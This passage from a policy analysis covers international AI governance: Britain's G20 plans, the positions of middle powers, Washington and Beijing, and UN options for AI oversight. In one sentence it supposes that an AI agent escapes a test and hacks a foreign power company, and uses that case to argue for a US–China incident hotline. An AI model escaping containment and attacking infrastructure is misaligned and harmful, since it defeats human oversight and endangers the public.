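The government has given even less explanation for not signing the Paris Call, which Synthesia, a London AI video company, did sign. Burnham joined President Emmanuel Macron's meeting, praised his work and offered AISI's expertise, but Downing Street's account, *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026), does not mention the declaration. When Britain refused to sign a different Paris text in February 2025, No 10 gave reasons and insisted "this isn't about the US", according to The Independent's *UK did not sign AI communique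 over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns*. This time ministers probably want to keep their position as a go-between, and perhaps AISI's access too, but they have given neither as a reason.

### Do middle powers have rules to coordinate?

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers what these jurisdictions have enacted or proposed for general-purpose AI on four subjects: assessing serious risks, evaluating models, banning some uses or capabilities, and reporting incidents. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions, which include the EU, had provisions on at least three.

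Only 22 per cent of the provisions were in binding law. None of the jurisdictions outside the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models. Bans were nearly four times as likely to cover how a system is used as what it can do, so authorities would usually have to wait for harm before acting. Eleven jurisdictions had at least one provision on each of the four subjects, but only five had more than one on each.

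These figures count provisions without measuring their strength, and one well-enforced duty could matter more than a dozen guidelines. Even so, if these governments agreed on common rules for developers now, most would have little domestic law to align. Schwab and colleagues conclude that countries can fill many of the gaps at home before they reach an international agreement.

Anton Leicht, a policy analyst, doubts that countries with no frontier AI developer should try to constrain developers elsewhere. As Schwab and colleagues summarise his argument, the EU has repeatedly delayed parts of its AI Act and would find it politically risky to enforce the law against American developers. He also argues that international agreements cannot bind a US government that treats control of its own AI industry as a strategic necessity. Foreign rules could once influence technology companies without much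 attention from Washington, but AI is now too prominent for that. Countries with no frontier developer suffer AI's disruption and get few of its gains, and Leicht would have them concentrate on how people use AI within their borders.

Much depends on whether the rules of a buyer such as the EU can change the model itself. Schwab and colleagues set out both sides. When the EU tightened its data protection law, many companies rebuilt their systems once and used the new version worldwide. An AI developer may instead be able to sell an identical model everywhere and write extra risk assessments for Europe, which would improve the documentation there but not the model. The opposing argument is that the EU's code of practice requires safety measures in the model, and separate versions would cost too much, so every customer benefits.

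Leicht is probably right about how American laboratories build models, but he may underrate common standards. Seven or eight governments that buy a lot of software could refuse bids that lack test results in an agreed format. The US government might object, but it would struggle to present this as control of American research.

The middle powers also lack an obvious leader. Carney has discussed a "technology stability" board with other leaders, and his AI minister, Evan Solomon, brought like-minded ministers together on 18 September. But *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that when reporters asked Solomon whether Canada was leading internationally, he pointed to domestic legislation and to $150 million for Bengio's work on safer AI. Carney does not seem to think middle powers are enough, since he calls for Canada and France to join forces with the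 United States and China (Yeni Şafak, *Carney urges major AI powers to ensure 'safe, effective' tech*).

### What Washington and Beijing want

Donald Trump used his General Assembly speech on 22 September to reject any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). He said the US led the world in the technology and would continue to do so safely, with the Justice Department watching it closely. The Journal (2026) reported that he has called concerns about AI a "hoax" and wants people to call it "super intelligence", because "artificial" makes it sound fake. CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Beating China is one of Trump's main economic and security priorities, according to *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an Associated Press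 report carried by WSOC-TV.

A better argument for this position than the president's is that an international limit might bind American companies, which journalists and courts can scrutinise, more tightly than Chinese ones. Nobody can yet verify whether a determined state is complying with such a limit, so an American official could reasonably refuse to be the first to accept one.

Kratsios, the president's science adviser, raised a narrower objection at the Security Council the next day. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), he warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". This position leaves room for dialogue, and the US still belongs to the Network. Its Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also joined Macron's meeting in November. The administration seems to object mainly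 to an outside body having authority over American companies.

The Chinese government's stated position is closer to the middle powers'. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, it called for AI to remain under human control and supported UN discussions about an international institution to govern AI. It also opposed exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' development of AI, a complaint aimed largely at American restrictions on chips. In July 2025 Li Qiang, the Chinese premier, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China wants to host in Shanghai.

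China nevertheless did not sign the Call for Control. Supporting human control in principle requires no concessions, whereas mandatory tests could mean letting outsiders examine DeepSeek's or Alibaba's unreleased models. China may also want easier access to advanced chips in return for accepting checks. The UK cannot offer that, because the United States controls most of the relevant exports.

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI accidents. Trump was due to receive Xi Jinping, China's president, in Washington on 24 September, and two weeks later the Center on International Cooperation wrote of "a narrow US–China deal on AI incidents". Such a deal is much easier to reach than a limit on development, because each side gains from a warning even if it trusts the other very little.

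The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. A hotline for AI would serve the same purpose. Suppose an American developer's agent escapes from a test and breaks into a Chinese power company. Officials in Beijing would want to know within hours whether this was an attack. American officials could use the hotline to tell them that it was an accident and explain how to stop the agent.

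A hotline is useful only if the other government answers. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the US shot down a Chinese balloon. A hotline would also do little unless developers reported incidents quickly, because a government can only warn others about incidents it knows about.

### The G20 and the Manchester Compact

Burnham hopes to bring both powers into one agreement through the G20. He wants its leaders to adopt the Manchester Compact in November 2027, based on his four guardrails: human control, openness about risks, independent checks and public benefit. The G20 is one of the few regular leaders' meetings that include the US, China, India and the EU, and it is small enough to negotiate a text. In New York he promised that Britain would be an "honest broker" and work towards "a single set of global principles and standards".

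Burnham's model is Gordon Brown, who used Britain's last G20 presidency to organise a response to the financial crisis, according to a Politico analysis carried by the Greek site enikos.gr. Leaders created the Financial Stability Board at the 2009 London summit. It coordinates rules that national regulators then put into their own law, but it cannot overrule the regulators. A similar board for AI might be possible despite Kratsios's objection. But in 2009 every member was already in an economic crisis, and the US wanted a common response.

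Most of the work under the Compact would fall to the United States and China. Their governments would have to require, or at least allow, developers to report incidents and admit independent experts. The other members could help run the checks, act on the warnings and pursue criminals who misuse AI within their borders.

Some British officials would first seek international agreement on technical standards that companies could largely police themselves. Many of these standards are already under discussion. The officials would then seek a formal agreement on regulation, although they expect the US, China or both to resist it. Starting with standards makes sense, but self-policing would not satisfy the guardrail on independent checks.

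Britain takes over the G20 presidency in Miami later in December. The summit there has no separate session on AI, and the war in Ukraine is likely to dominate. Jonathan Black, a former British G20 negotiator, told Politico that leaders' representatives usually use their first meetings, in December or January and then in March, to work out what a summit will try to agree. Britain therefore has about three months to decide what it wants and find supporters.

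People close to the process doubt that it is ready. Burnham's team drew up the four guardrails the weekend before he presented them to MPs. Lord Clement-Jones, who chairs Parliament's all-party group on AI, thinks they need much more work. One Labour MP told Politico that neither Beijing nor Washington knew what Britain wanted from the G20. An unnamed senior figure suggested building "a coalition of the willing" instead, which would not require everyone to agree.

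Britain would already have some support within the G20. Australia, Canada, Germany, South Africa and Türkiye signed the Call for Control. So did the European Commission, and the EU is a G20 member. Including France and Britain, the leaders of eight of the 21 members have publicly supported something similar. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, has also said he would like the G7 and Britain's G20 presidency to take up the initiative, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*. The eight G20 members could adopt common reporting rules even if the full group agreed only on general principles.

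### Is Britain an honest broker?

China has good reason to doubt that Britain is neutral, because Britain has an intelligence alliance with the US and AISI depends on American developers. But a broker does not have to be neutral. In 1978 the US, Israel's closest ally, brokered an agreement between Israel and Egypt at Camp David. Egypt accepted American mediation partly because it thought the US could influence Israel. The US could also offer both countries aid.

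Burnham would have to show that he can influence Trump, and there is little evidence that he can, except that AISI has regained access to American models. He can offer other countries AISI's help in testing models, as he has promised. That help is a real incentive for developing countries. It is probably worth something to the US and China when they negotiate test methods, but very little when they discuss giving up a lead.

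Britain has not obviously benefited from staying out of both calls. France led the Paris Call, and Bessent still came to the meeting. Britain could sign the Paris Call now at little diplomatic risk, and would then have a say in the common framework. Waiting is easier to defend for the Call for Control, because the mandatory testing it calls for is closer to what Trump rejects. Still, Australia, Canada and Germany signed it even though they all need good relations with Washington.

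### An agreement open to all states

AI came up in 128 of 194 speeches at the UN General Assembly this year, up from five speeches four years ago, according to the Center on International Cooperation. Most of the countries that raised it will never host a frontier developer, but they will have to deal with the consequences of the technology. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, complained that technology companies were bypassing the UN. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, was more worried that the benefits would be shared unequally. A private agreement between the countries that own the technology would not address either concern.

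A universal agreement could also stop developers from moving to avoid the rules. If only 30 countries agreed to limit dangerous training, a company might build its next data centre in a country outside the agreement.

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has called for a framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. On 23 November he asked countries to develop it within a year, Al Jazeera reported. His term ends this month, so his successor will have to persuade them.

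The leaders who signed the Call for Control suggest a UN-based institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models reach certain capabilities. They have not specified which capabilities or what powers the institution would have (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). Alexander Stubb, Finland's president, prefers a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency within the UN, but would consider other arrangements so that governments do not reject the idea because of the UN's name.

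British politicians have made bolder proposals. Jones wrote an open letter to the prime minister and the OECD, urging the UN to intervene in "the unsafe development of super intelligence", according to Mondaq. Sir Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, wants a global treaty to pause work on superintelligence, and an agency to enforce it. More than 70 MPs and peers backed a bill by the Labour MP Alex Sobel to ban superintelligence. The bill would also have Britain lead an international coalition for a worldwide ban. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported the government's reply that this was not the right approach. When asked in the House of Lords what talks the government was holding on regulating superintelligence, Lord Wood of Anfield cited AISI's work with its counterparts and the Network, and mentioned no talks on a treaty.

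The main difficulty with a UN framework for AI is time. The International Atomic Energy Agency began work in July 1957, more than three and a half years after President Eisenhower proposed it in December 1953, even with strong American support throughout. Setting up a framework for AI in one year, against American opposition, would require a much vaguer agreement or much more luck.

Some campaigners therefore want governments to act at home now. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on AI risk, wants every country to license developers, hold executives criminally liable for serious harm and shut unsafe companies out of its market (Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*). Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, argues that a worldwide agreement would take years, while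 the EU and the US could already use existing AI and hacking laws against developers (cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*). Spielkamp's proposal is more practical for Britain's allies because it does not depend on new laws. Small countries that excluded a developer might just lose access to its models, but the EU and the US have enough customers to make the threat of exclusion serious.

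The Security Council offers a faster route than a treaty. In 2004 it required every state to have laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists, and no parliament had to ratify the resolution. The Council held its first meeting on the dangers of frontier AI in September. It could similarly require states to investigate serious AI incidents and warn those affected. But the US, China, Russia, France and Britain can each block a resolution, and many of the other 188 UN members would resent five governments having a veto over rules for a technology everyone uses.

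The IAEA's history suggests an order in which different groups of countries could join. Eight mostly Western countries, including Britain, drafted its statute. Four more, including the Soviet Union and India, then joined them, and 81 countries debated and approved the text in 1956. The small group started the work, bringing in rivals made the agreement workable, and the conference gave other countries a say. An AI agreement could follow the same order if the early drafters left room for China to change the text.

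### Where a small group is enough

The table applies Hirshleifer's distinction to what partnerships can cover. "Enough" means that the group could achieve something useful without waiting for anyone else.

| Function | Britain and the US | Middle powers | G20 | All states | Must both the US and China take part? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to closed American models | Enough | Not enough without the US | Could endorse the principle | Adds little | No, only the US |
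| Warnings | Enough for secret findings about American models | Enough for incidents on their own networks | Could connect China to others | Needed so that every victim has a contact | Only for incidents between them |
| Standards | Enough to write good tests | Enough to use them when buying AI | Best chance of wide use | Slow, but gives small countries a say | Not to start, but yes for worldwide use |
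| Research | Enough | Enough | More money and scientists | More languages and local knowledge | No |
| Limits on development | Not enough | Not enough | Could work if both powers agreed | Needed later, to stop developers moving | Yes |

Limits on development are the clearest weakest-link case, because they fail if any country able to train a dangerous model breaks them. Suppose each such country has a 90 per cent chance of keeping an agreed limit, independently of the others. With two countries, the chance that both keep it is 0.9², or 81 per cent. With five, the chance that all keep it is 59 per cent, and with ten it is 35 per cent. Today the United States and China are the only two that clearly matter, but more countries will be able to break a limit as better methods make training cheaper. A limit that needs two signatories to work in 2027 may need many more a few years later.
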